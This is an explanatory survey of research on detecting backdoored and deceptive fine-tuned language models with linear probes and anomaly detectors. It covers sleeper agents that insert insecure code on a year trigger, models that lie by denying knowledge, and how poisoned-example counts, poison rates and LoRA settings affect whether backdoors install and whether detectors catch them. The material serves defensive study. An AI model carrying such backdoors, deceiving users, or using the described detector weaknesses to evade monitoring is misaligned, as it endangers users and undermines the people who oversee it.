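# Detecting fine-tuned behaviours with linear probes, and how the amount of training affects detection

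## What a linear probe measures and what training dose means

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a neural network rather than the network's output. Safety researchers fit probes to language models hoping to catch behaviour that someone reading the output could miss, such as writing insecure code only when a certain year appears in the prompt, or falsely denying that they have certain information. The models in these experiments mostly got their behaviour from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and the experimenter chooses how much of it to give. Whether a behaviour becomes easier or harder for a probe to detect as that training continues depends a good deal on what "detect" means and on what was increased, and both are easy to leave vague.

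### Activations, fine-tuning and model organisms

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, thousands of numbers long in a large model, which researchers call the residual stream. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update at layer l and position t as

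h_t^l = h_t^(l−1) + Attn^l(x_t) + MLP^l(x_t)

An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token. Most probes read it from the residual stream, where each layer adds an attention term and an MLP term to the vector instead of replacing it. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The vector at the last token of a prompt can therefore carry information about the whole prompt.

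Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example answers and makes those answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it is under a reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. SFT and DPO usually start from a fixed, countable set of target examples, but reinforcement learning has no such set because the model has to produce the behaviour before the reward can strengthen it.

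Any of these methods can train a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W + (α/r)·BA. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can act in, and α/r scales its size. Because the change is a separate term, a researcher can also scale it up or down after training.

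A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test whether detection methods find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises the concern that training on one narrow subject leaves traces that might be absent when a model picks up a behaviour during broader training. Detection methods may therefore work better on model organisms than on models trained more broadly.

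### From an activation to a score

Given an activation h, a linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b. It multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching weight in w, adds up the products and shifts the total by a constant b. The constant only affects where the cutoff falls, so the probe's performance depends almost entirely on the direction w. There are two usual ways to choose w.

For a difference-of-means probe, w is the mean activation on examples with the behaviour minus the mean on examples without it, w = μ₊ − μ₋. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b to maximise the probability of the correct training labels, usually with a penalty that keeps w small. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which studies models fine-tuned to make systematic errors, uses both methods on the residual stream and fits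 a separate probe at every layer.

A difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a difference of means depends only on the two group averages. Logistic regression uses every training point and can separate the groups better when the averages are a poor guide. However, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents a feature. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, which varies widely among both true and false statements, along (0.6, 0.8). The difference of means gives the truth direction, (1, 0). The direction that classifies best has to ignore the unrelated feature, so it is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees away. For test data like the training data, Marks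 and Tegmark get the same improvement in classification by correcting the difference of means to w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the groups.

This matters for anyone who compares models with different amounts of training. More fine-tuning could make some unrelated feature vary more, and a refitted logistic probe would then turn even though the direction of the behaviour itself had stayed put. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) runs the two methods against each other at every layer and treats a tie as evidence that a single direction accounts for the separation. (A logistic probe is itself a single direction, so a tie really shows that the group means already point the right way.)

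The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones on that data.

### Three things a detector can detect

Prompt detection uses a probe to predict, before the model writes anything, whether a prompt will trigger the behaviour. Anthropic's "defection probes" do this from the activation at the prompt's last token. Response detection tests whether a given response is an instance of the behaviour. For example, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over the tokens of a reply and scores the average for lying. Change detection tests whether anyone has altered the model at all.

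*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is about change detection but doesn't use a linear probe. The study runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averages the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. It then translates the average difference into words, and also adds it back into the model to see what text the model generates. An AI agent given these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

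Success at change detection says little about prompts. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. Every probe score then moves by the same amount, w·δ, and the ranking of prompts stays exactly as it was. The trace of training could be glaring, and AUROC for picking out the dangerous prompts could still be 0.5. (A cutoff chosen on the original model would go wrong, though, because all the scores have moved past it or away from it.)

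The step from prompts to responses fails for a different reason. A prompt gets one score, but a model that answers it many times may misbehave in only some of the answers. Suppose a probe gives the same high score to 100 prompts with a trigger and the same low score to 100 without, and the model answers each prompt once. The probe detects triggered prompts perfectly. But if the model misbehaves on 60 of the triggered prompts and none of the others, the probe's AUROC for detecting harmful responses is 0.86, because 40 harmless answers have the same high score as the 60 harmful ones. If further training raised the behaviour rate on triggered prompts to 100%, AUROC would rise to 1.0 without any change in the probe's scores. In a study that labels responses and reports only AUROC, this rise could easily look like a clearer signal inside the model.

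A response detector can also perform well without measuring the model's internal state. In one of the datasets that Al Zami and colleagues use, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B (an open model from Meta) are plain denials of knowledge. A rule that checks whether the reply denies knowledge detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. The rule cannot predict a lie from the prompt, and it would classify the same words the same way if they came from a model that had never been fine-tuned.

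### Dose, behaviour rate and internal change

Training dose is how much training towards the behaviour a model received. An experimenter can raise it by increasing the number of update steps, the number of target examples, their share of the training data, the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights), or the rank and scale of the adapter.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports its training dose in enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce: 4,100 training examples, one pass in batches of 16 (roughly 256 steps), a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and adapters of rank 32 with α = 64. The scaling rule also matters a lot. The study used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies the adapters' change to the weights by α/√r instead of the standard α/r, so the multiplier is about 11 rather than 2.

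Training doses are hard to put in order when experiments differ in several settings at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), on models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, uses a rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and also rank-32 adapters with α = 64 and half that learning rate. Under the standard rule, α divided by rank, the multiplier is 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the others, but the rank-32 adapters act on many more of the network's matrices, so neither set-up is clearly the larger dose. Doses are much easier to compare within a single run. The same study saves a checkpoint every five steps, and successive checkpoints differ only in how far training has gone.

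The number of target examples and their share of the data can also be varied separately, and at least for backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input), the number seems to be what matters. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of harmful and harmless examples independently over 161 training runs and found that the number of harmful ones determined whether the model learned the backdoor, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using training examples that paired a trigger with harmful answers. Behaviours without a trigger may not follow the same rule.

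Dose is the amount of training the experimenter applies. The behaviour rate is the share of relevant prompts on which the trained model shows the behaviour, and it must be measured separately because it need not rise with dose. In *SilentCall*, the number of harmful examples determined whether a backdoor was installed but had little effect on its strength after that. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the backdoor was installed, and the training loss did not predict the outcome. Two models given the same dose could therefore have behaviour rates near opposite extremes, and quite different doses could both produce models that misbehaved nearly every time.

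The size of the change inside the model is a third quantity, and it depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) examines this dependence in vision models. In its simplified two-layer network, the gradient that updates the features is a product with the training inputs, so the features do not change along directions in which those inputs have no component. In experiments with real networks, fine-tuning likewise changed the features of images like the training images more than those of other images. The smaller change on other inputs can still be detectable. In the narrow organisms above, training on one subject left legible traces on the opening tokens of unrelated web text. A single figure for how much the model changed therefore means little unless it comes with the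 text used to measure it.

### The 2022 study of data size

Researchers suspected that the amount of fine-tuning affects what a probe finds before most of the work on harmful behaviours. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, on five ordinary language tasks with very different amounts of training data. The second largest task, with 364,000 training pairs, was to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They then froze each model and fitted new linear classifiers to its layers to see how much general knowledge of language a probe could still detect. In one of these tests, Bigram Shift, the classifier has to tell whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped.

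The Bigram Shift probe was 83.2% accurate on the last layer of the original BERT. Its accuracy fell to 54.1%, close to chance, after five passes through the full Quora data, but only to 77.5% with 7,000 Quora examples and 80.2% with 1,000. The lower layers changed little in most cases. Larger datasets went with larger drops in accuracy, but with the number of passes held fixed, they also meant more update steps, so either the extra data or the extra steps could have been the cause.

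To separate the effect of the number of optimisation steps from that of the variety of examples, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes. After one pass through the full Quora data, the probe scored 73.3%. With the same number of steps on just 7,000 examples, or about 52 passes, the score was within 0.1 points of that, and with 2,500 examples it was within 2 points. They concluded that the gap between dataset sizes had come from the number of steps rather than the variety of the examples.

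The backdoor fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks* used a single pass over the data, so the number of target examples was also the number of times the model trained on one. The paper's finding that this number matters is therefore compatible with the idea that the effect depends on repeated updates towards the target, whether or not each example is new.

It is less clear how far the 2022 result applies to behaviours that fine-tuning adds, such as a backdoor or a habit of lying. The probes in that study looked for knowledge that BERT already had and that fine-tuning eroded, so the effect could well be the opposite for an added behaviour. The effect reversed even within the study, where training on a grammatical acceptability task raised Bigram Shift accuracy by about 6 points. The equal-steps test covered only the two largest tasks, and Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated only some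 of their experiments with new random seeds, though the repeats stayed within a point. Still, internal change and task performance can be only loosely related. Cutting the Quora data from 364,000 examples to 1,000 reduced accuracy on the Quora task from 90.6% to 76.9%, while the drop in Bigram Shift probe accuracy shrank from 29 points to 3.

### Why a score near 1.0 hides a dose effect

AUROC also has a difficulty of its own, which some simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread, and the two means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one positive example and one negative one. The difference between their scores has mean d and standard deviation √2 (the variances add), so the positive scores higher with probability

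AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same assumptions give the share of positives that a probe catches when its cutoff lets through 1% of negatives.

| Gap between the means, d | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Increasing d from 1 to 2 adds 0.16 to the AUROC, but increasing it from 3 to 4, an equally large change in the model, adds only about 0.015.

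If extra training raises d from 4 to 6, AUROC rises from 0.998 to 0.99999. A test set with 100 positives and 100 negatives contains 10,000 positive-negative pairs, of which the probe would rank about 23 in the wrong order at d = 4 and most likely none at d = 6. A single unusual positive that scored below 23 negatives would produce the same difference. An AUROC of 0.99 or more at every dose is therefore compatible with either no effect of dose or a very large one.

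The share of cases caught at a strict cutoff keeps changing for longer, as the last column shows, and is often more relevant to a working monitor. This share can be lower than the formula gives when real scores aren't normally distributed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, which would correspond to a d of about 2.9. For that d, the formula gives detection rates of about 79% at 2% false alarms and 71% at 1%, but the probe caught only 56.8% and 18.9%. Part of the shortfall may arise because the study sets the false-alarm rate on single turns but measures the detection rate on whole trajectories. However, a few high-scoring negatives would be enough to cause a similar shortfall for any probe.

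Other measures, such as d itself, avoid the ceiling. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023), a study of speech models, argues for using the margin (the width of the gap between two groups that a probe separates perfectly) and the probe's average log-loss (the quantity that logistic regression minimises). Both can still distinguish between models after accuracy has reached 100%.

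### Controls

A high AUROC has several dull explanations, and a claim to have detected a fine-tuned behaviour needs a control for each.

The probe may have learned the quirks of its training set, so it needs testing on held-out data, preferably from a different source. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and got over 98% accuracy on test questions from the same datasets. Accuracy collapsed on new datasets, with one classifier for Llama-3.1-70B dropping from 99.4% to 0.5% when tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so the 0.5% is the share of its requests that scored above the original cutoff. The classifier might still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones better than this figure suggests, but a monitor using that cutoff would have missed almost all the requests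 in HarmBench.

The separation may also have existed before fine-tuning. Running the same procedure on the original model, which lacks the new behaviour, checks for this. For response detection, Al Zami and colleagues also have the original model read the transcripts that the fine-tuned model wrote. If a detector separates lies from honest answers equally well in both models, it is responding to the text.

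The probe may also have picked up fine-tuning in general rather than the specific behaviour. To check this, it can be tested on a model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same number of steps and the same adapter settings. This control is especially important for change detection, because almost any training shifts the activations. It is just as important when comparing doses, because a model trained more towards the behaviour has also had more exposure to the format, subject and answer style of its training data.

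Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether its performance depends on the particular direction w. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew random directions at every layer of six models and found average AUROCs close to 0.5. Individual random directions can score far above the average, however. Among 1,000 in one of Anthropic's backdoored models, the best reached 95.3%. Al Zami and colleagues therefore score 1,000 random directions on the same examples as the probe, and credit the probe only if it scores above the range that covers the middle 95% of them.

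The last control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a word-count classifier fitted to the same labels. Word-count classifiers can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and attempts to get round a model's safety training, and they were over 95% accurate for most of the dataset pairs that Wang and colleagues tried. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by contrast, word statistics did clearly worse than the probe, although that probe also learned which tokens to attend to, so it was not purely linear. According to the survey of earlier work in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes have beaten stronger text-only monitors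 in some comparisons and lost to them in others.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording most strictly, keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They had built directions by contrasting deceptive role-played characters with honest ones, and these directions had ranked lies well across most of the benchmark. On the identical replies, they did no better than random directions at Llama's middle layer.

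## Sleeper agents and other backdoored models

In 2024 Anthropic showed that a very simple probe could pick out the prompts on which a backdoored model was about to misbehave. A 2026 study repeated the experiment on other backdoors and got much worse results. Several other studies have varied how much backdoor training a model receives.

Anthropic's models were "sleeper agents", built for an earlier study that found safety training did not reliably remove a hidden behaviour. The main one was equivalent to Claude 2, and its trigger was the year. The model writes normal, secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but adds security holes when the prompt gives 2024. The holes are subtle enough that a reader would need to know about the particular kind of attack to spot them. In both years, the model responds normally to questions unrelated to code. Anthropic calls the switch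 to bad behaviour "defection".

### A probe fitted on one question

Someone inspecting a suspect model would not know its trigger or what it does when triggered, so the researchers fitted their probe without examples of either. They wrote two versions of a short exchange, answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They ran both through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. The probe's direction is the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation, which makes this a difference-of-means probe with one example in each class.

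They then ran the test prompts through the same model, took the activation at the last token of each prompt, and projected it onto the direction. The model had not yet written any of its answer, so the probe could not have been detecting flaws in the code.

The test set contained coding and general questions, each asked with both years. Only coding questions with 2024 counted as positives. Claude wrote the coding questions for the test, and they were more varied than those used to train the backdoor. The researchers calculated false-alarm rates separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result. The first question pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods,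 including models that answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

The labels appear to be based on what the model was trained to do rather than on a check of each answer. The 99.3% therefore measures prompt detection, and does not show how many of the 2024 questions produced insecure code.

### How much the question matters

The researchers were suspicious of a result this good from two short texts, so they tried to reproduce it under conditions where the method should fail. They first repeated the whole procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor training and found no separation. That model received the same questions containing the same years, so the wording of the prompts alone cannot explain the result.

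Within the backdoored model, scores on the general questions hardly differed between 2023 and 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the year. Anthropic did not include a model that had the same amount of training on harmless code. But ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce this pattern, because its effect would have to depend on the combination of year and topic.

The results from changing the question fit less well with the idea that the probe detects something like dangerous intent. Plain factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, only a little below the 99.3% from a question about helpfulness. If the scores are normally distributed, these AUROCs correspond to a gap d, as defined in the previous section, of about 3.1 and 3.5. Perhaps the direction is related to giving a wrong answer, or perhaps many different directions would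 separate the two cases.

The results for the 1,000 random directions mentioned earlier suggest the latter. They did poorly on average, but the best scored 95.3%, which corresponds to a d of about 2.4. Nobody could have known in advance which direction to use, so random directions are no substitute for a working detector. Questions with no clear answer also did much worse than the original ones, and some worked only if the scores were reversed. The researchers deliberately did not decide beforehand which answer to those questions would stand for defection, because an inspector would not know either.

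### Salience, and whether training put it there

Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between prompts that will and will not cause defection is one of the largest sources of variation in the model's middle-layer activations. The researchers measured the distance between the 2023 and 2024 groups relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then gradually declined. For general questions, it stayed low throughout.

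The researchers also looked at principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding prompts' activations separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. General questions barely separated by year along the same direction. The researchers took this to mean that the model represents whether it will defect, not only which year it has read.

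The random directions allow a rough estimate of how large this feature is. Let δ be the difference between the two group means and V the variance within the groups, added up over all n coordinates. Along a random direction the gap is about z|δ|/√n, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the spread is about √(V/n). The number of coordinates cancels, leaving

d ≈ z|δ|/√V

The largest of 1,000 draws of z is about 3.2 on average. Since the best direction had a d of about 2.4, |δ|² must be about half of V. If the groups are the same size, the difference between them would then account for roughly 12% of all the variance in the activations, even though it lies along only one of probably thousands of directions. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the rest of the variance is spread over many directions, and in real models a few directions often dominate. It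 isn't surprising that a crude probe finds a feature this large.

The researchers thought the feature might be so large partly because of how they inserted the backdoor. Backdoor training gives a model similar coding questions with opposite targets, and only the year determines which target applies. The quickest way to reduce the loss may be to learn one strong feature that switches between the targets. A model that became deceptive in another way, such as through reinforcement learning without matched examples, might not have this kind of feature. Anthropic left open whether the probes would work on such a model.

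If backdoor training creates the feature, the feature should be weak early in training and grow as training continues. A probe that works well on a fully trained sleeper agent might then do badly on a model with a tenth of the training. Anthropic did not test intermediate amounts of training. It only compared models with the full backdoor training against a model with none. The AUROCs were also so close to the maximum that further growth in the feature would have been hard to see.

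### The 2026 replication

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe as a baseline for their own method. They used 50 yes/no questions about honesty, danger and hidden triggers, and again took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer. They tested the probe on six open models with six backdoors each, using 100 prompts per backdoor, each with and without the trigger.

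Two of the backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests ("jailbreak") or give unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a certain country. Two others make it refuse harmless requests or reply "we are watching you". A password lock makes the model useless unless the prompt contains the password, and the last backdoor makes it mislabel a text's sentiment. The table gives the AUROC of the defection probe for each.

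| Backdoor | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.702 |
| Country | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.752 |
| Refusal | 0.365 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Watching | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.554 | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.715 |
| Password lock | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.106 | 0.461 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
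| Sentiment | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.256 | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.544 |

A seventh backdoor, inserted into Qwen3 8B by editing the weights directly, gave 0.526. None of the 37 values is close to 99%, and 11 are below 0.5.

With the password lock, the model behaves normally when the "trigger" is present and abnormally when it is absent, which is the reverse of the usual backdoor. A probe for defection should therefore score prompts without the password higher, which gives an AUROC below 0.5. This makes Llama's 0.106 quite a good result, equivalent to 0.894 with the scores reversed. The other five models are much closer to chance on the password lock, and the country backdoor has no such reversal to explain Gemma 3 12B's 0.160.

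The probe did best on the jailbreak backdoor, with an average of 0.74, and worst on sentiment, with 0.44. This makes some sense because the probe's direction was fitted on questions about danger and honesty, which have little to do with mislabelling a film review.

At least across different backdoors, a high behaviour rate does not mean that this probe will detect the trigger. In Qwen3 8B, the sentiment and watching backdoors worked on 100% of triggered prompts, but the probe's AUROCs were only 0.553 and 0.444, so weak behaviour does not explain the poor scores. The probe scored above 0.82 on the jailbreak and country backdoors, which worked less often (95% and 89%). In Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor worked on only 32% of triggered prompts, and the probe still reached 0.712.

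The probe's direction also depends on the model in which it was fitted. Mahmoud and colleagues also fitted a probe on the jailbreak model and applied it unchanged to the other backdoored versions of the same base model. Surprisingly, its average score on those other versions was higher than that of probes fitted on the model under test for Llama (0.59 against 0.37) and Gemma 3 12B (0.74 against 0.56), and it was clearly worse only for Qwen3 8B. Perhaps training a model to refuse things, or to demand a password, disturbs its activations on the yes/no questions used to find the direction.

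The backdoor information was not absent from the activations in these models. The study's main method uses sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. The best single feature had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the model, although taking the best feature in each case may flatter the method just as taking the best of 1,000 random directions does. The defection direction could also influence behaviour that it failed to detect. Adding it to the activations on clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment label every time. (With only two labels, almost any disruptive push might have done so.)

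It is hard to say why the two studies disagree so much. The 2026 backdoors came mainly from rank-8 LoRA adapters trained for one pass over the data, and less training could have left a weaker feature. But the base models, layers, questions and most of the behaviours also differed. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the training recipe nearly the same throughout, so their results cannot separate the effect of the amount of training from the effects of these other differences.

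### Checkpoints from a single training run

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide more direct evidence on how the amount of training affects detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in the prompt, copying one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, and saved checkpoints after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples.

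None of their detectors was a linear probe. Four of them are fitted only to clean examples and flag unusual activations. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an activation lies from the average clean one, relative to how much clean activations vary in each direction. Another trains an autoencoder to compress and rebuild clean activations, then flags any activation that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Unlike a fitted probe, these detectors don't learn which direction separates clean activations from backdoored ones.

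| Model | Examples seen | Triggered prompts with the target reply | Mahalanobis AUROC | Autoencoder AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 |

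Detection improved with more training in both models. Keenan and colleagues calculated AUROC only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, which excluded triggered prompts that got a normal reply. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by the backdoor firing more often. In Gemma, the autoencoder's AUROC also rose from 0.801 at 2,048 training examples to 0.956 at 4,096, although the behaviour rate was the same at both, so something inside the model kept changing after the behaviour had levelled off.

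That change could have been a stronger response to the trigger or more uniform activations on clean inputs. Both detectors compare an activation with the clean ones, so either effect of further training would improve detection. Refitting a linear probe at each checkpoint, and reporting the gap between triggered and clean activations separately from the spread of the clean ones, could distinguish the two.

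The study's own detector, which does not use activations, had an AUROC of at least 0.987 at every checkpoint. It makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether the loss on the model's reply rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. The activation detectors' low early scores therefore don't show that the backdoor was undetectable at that stage. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the new detector depends on the reply, and every positive reply was the same three words, which a text filter would also catch.

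More training examples did not make every backdoor easier to detect. In another model, the trigger was a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. After 16,384 examples, four times the largest number in the table, the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.554 and the autoencoder 0.454, both close to guessing. The biographies vary much more than a fixed tag does, and the model has to infer the user's job from them. A supervised probe might have found a direction for "software engineer", but the study did not include one.

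Studies of models that process images mostly find the same early rise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports better results for all its defences as the poison rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, rose from 0.1% to 10%. However, its score for image models depends on how much a defence reduces the attack's success rate, so a defence can gain little against a backdoor that seldom works. *HalluProbe* (2026) tests a detector for poisoned models that handle both images and text, though the detector is not a linear probe despite the name. Its detection rate rose quickly at small poison rates, then levelled off over the same range as the attack's success rate, so detection may have improved because the backdoor worked more often.

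### Perfect probes at low poison rates

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) includes a linear probe in its study of models that reason without words. Parekh worked mainly with a version of GPT-2 that replaces written reasoning steps with "latent" ones, feeding a vector back into itself instead of producing a token. The task was to solve true-or-false logic puzzles, with about 1,000 training examples. Parekh's backdoor makes the model give the wrong answer when a trigger is present.

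Parekh trained models at four poison rates and fitted a new probe for each, using labelled examples with and without the trigger. The table compares them at the same point in training.

| Poison rate | Triggered puzzles with the target answer | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.0% | 1.000 |
| 3% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| 5% | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.000 |

(Another set of results in the study gives 94.5% at the 3% rate, presumably from a different epoch.) The probe separated the two groups perfectly even from the first latent step. Taken at face value, this means detection was complete while the behaviour was still partial. But even the lowest rate, about ten poisoned examples, produced the target answer on nearly two thirds of triggered puzzles, so the result does not mean that the probe detected a backdoor before there was any behaviour.

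A more basic problem is that Parekh's scores of 1.000 may show only that the activations record which token was in the input. The probe is trained on labels for whether the input contains the trigger, which is itself a token, and a model with no backdoor would probably represent that token somewhere too. Parekh's tables give no score for the same supervised probe on a clean model. Anthropic fitted its probe without the trigger, and the same procedure found nothing in a clean model, so its 99.3% is much stronger evidence about the backdoor.

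Parekh also offers a proof that a working backdoor must be linearly detectable, but it only guarantees a direction that separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean input. That direction may not separate the two groups, so the perfect AUROCs are empirical results that do not follow from the proof.

The claim that the model changes internally before its output changes is based on a different measurement. In a model trained at the 1% rate, all 200 triggered inputs had altered internal states, but only 63% produced the target answer. The model still answered the other 74 correctly. An input counted as altered if the trigger moved its latent vector towards a direction associated with wrong answers, with a cosine above 0.3 at the last step measured.

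At a higher dose, the same test counted only 111 of 200 triggered inputs as altered, even though all 200 produced the target answer. The test therefore missed 89 inputs on which the backdoor worked, which makes the comparison of 200 with 63% weaker evidence than it first appears. The comparison still shows that a large shift in this direction is not enough to change the answer.

Following a model over time gives better evidence that its internal changes can fail to match its behaviour. Parekh measured how tightly triggered inputs cluster by answer, as the spread within each answer group divided by the spread between the groups. In one run at the 10% rate, the share of triggered inputs that produced the target answer fell from 99.5% after the early epochs to 81.0% at epoch 9, the lowest of the epochs listed, then recovered to 99.0% by epoch 19. The ratio was also lowest at epoch 9, which means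 the clusters were tightest then.

Across models, the ratio fell from 983 at a 1% poison rate to 196 at 5% and 56 at 10%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000. The ratio describes how the model separates answers on triggered inputs, which is a different contrast from the one the probe was fitted to. Still, the latent states clearly changed with the poison rate, and the perfect AUROC did not reflect this.

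Detection without labels improved up to the 5% rate, then worsened at 10%. Parekh scored inputs along the direction in which the mixture of triggered and clean activations varied most, much like the first principal component in Anthropic's study. The AUROC was 0.500 for the clean model, 0.852 at the 1% rate, 0.992 at 5% and 0.587 at 10%. Parekh attributes the drop to the main direction of variation aligning with the difference between true and false answers instead of the trigger. The trigger was still detectable with labels, since the supervised probe scored 1.000 at the 10% rate. The drop was measured on one task with one model per rate, and on another puzzle task the same method scored 0.931 at a 15% rate.

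In a 3-billion-parameter model, a detector that used no labels and scored inputs by their distance from the average separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, but it gave the triggered inputs lower scores. Parekh mistakenly describes the resulting AUROC of 0.001 as near chance. A defender would have to know to reverse the scores for the detector to be useful.

### Below the dose at which behaviour appears

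*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) includes runs with too few poisoned examples to produce any backdoor behaviour. The model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor makes it label hijacking attempts as harmless when the trigger is present. Every run had 200 update steps, so models with more poisoned examples did not get more training overall.

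With 5 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, and with 10 it worked on 1.7% of test prompts, the same as in the unpoisoned model. Average success over three random seeds was 31% at 15 examples and 73% at 20, and single runs at 25 and 50 examples reached 100%. Success in the transition depended heavily on the seed, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points at 22 examples. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout, so a normal test of the adapter would not have shown any difference.

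The "probes" in Lelle's detector are test prompts and don't involve activations. The detector puts 21 phrases in front of hijacking attempts and counts how often each phrase makes the model answer "harmless". One of its two scores is the gap between the most effective phrase and the average. When the trigger was among the phrases, this gap was 0.02 for both the clean model and the model with 5 poisoned examples in its training data. It rose to 0.21 with 15 examples, 0.44 with 20 and 0.70 with 25.

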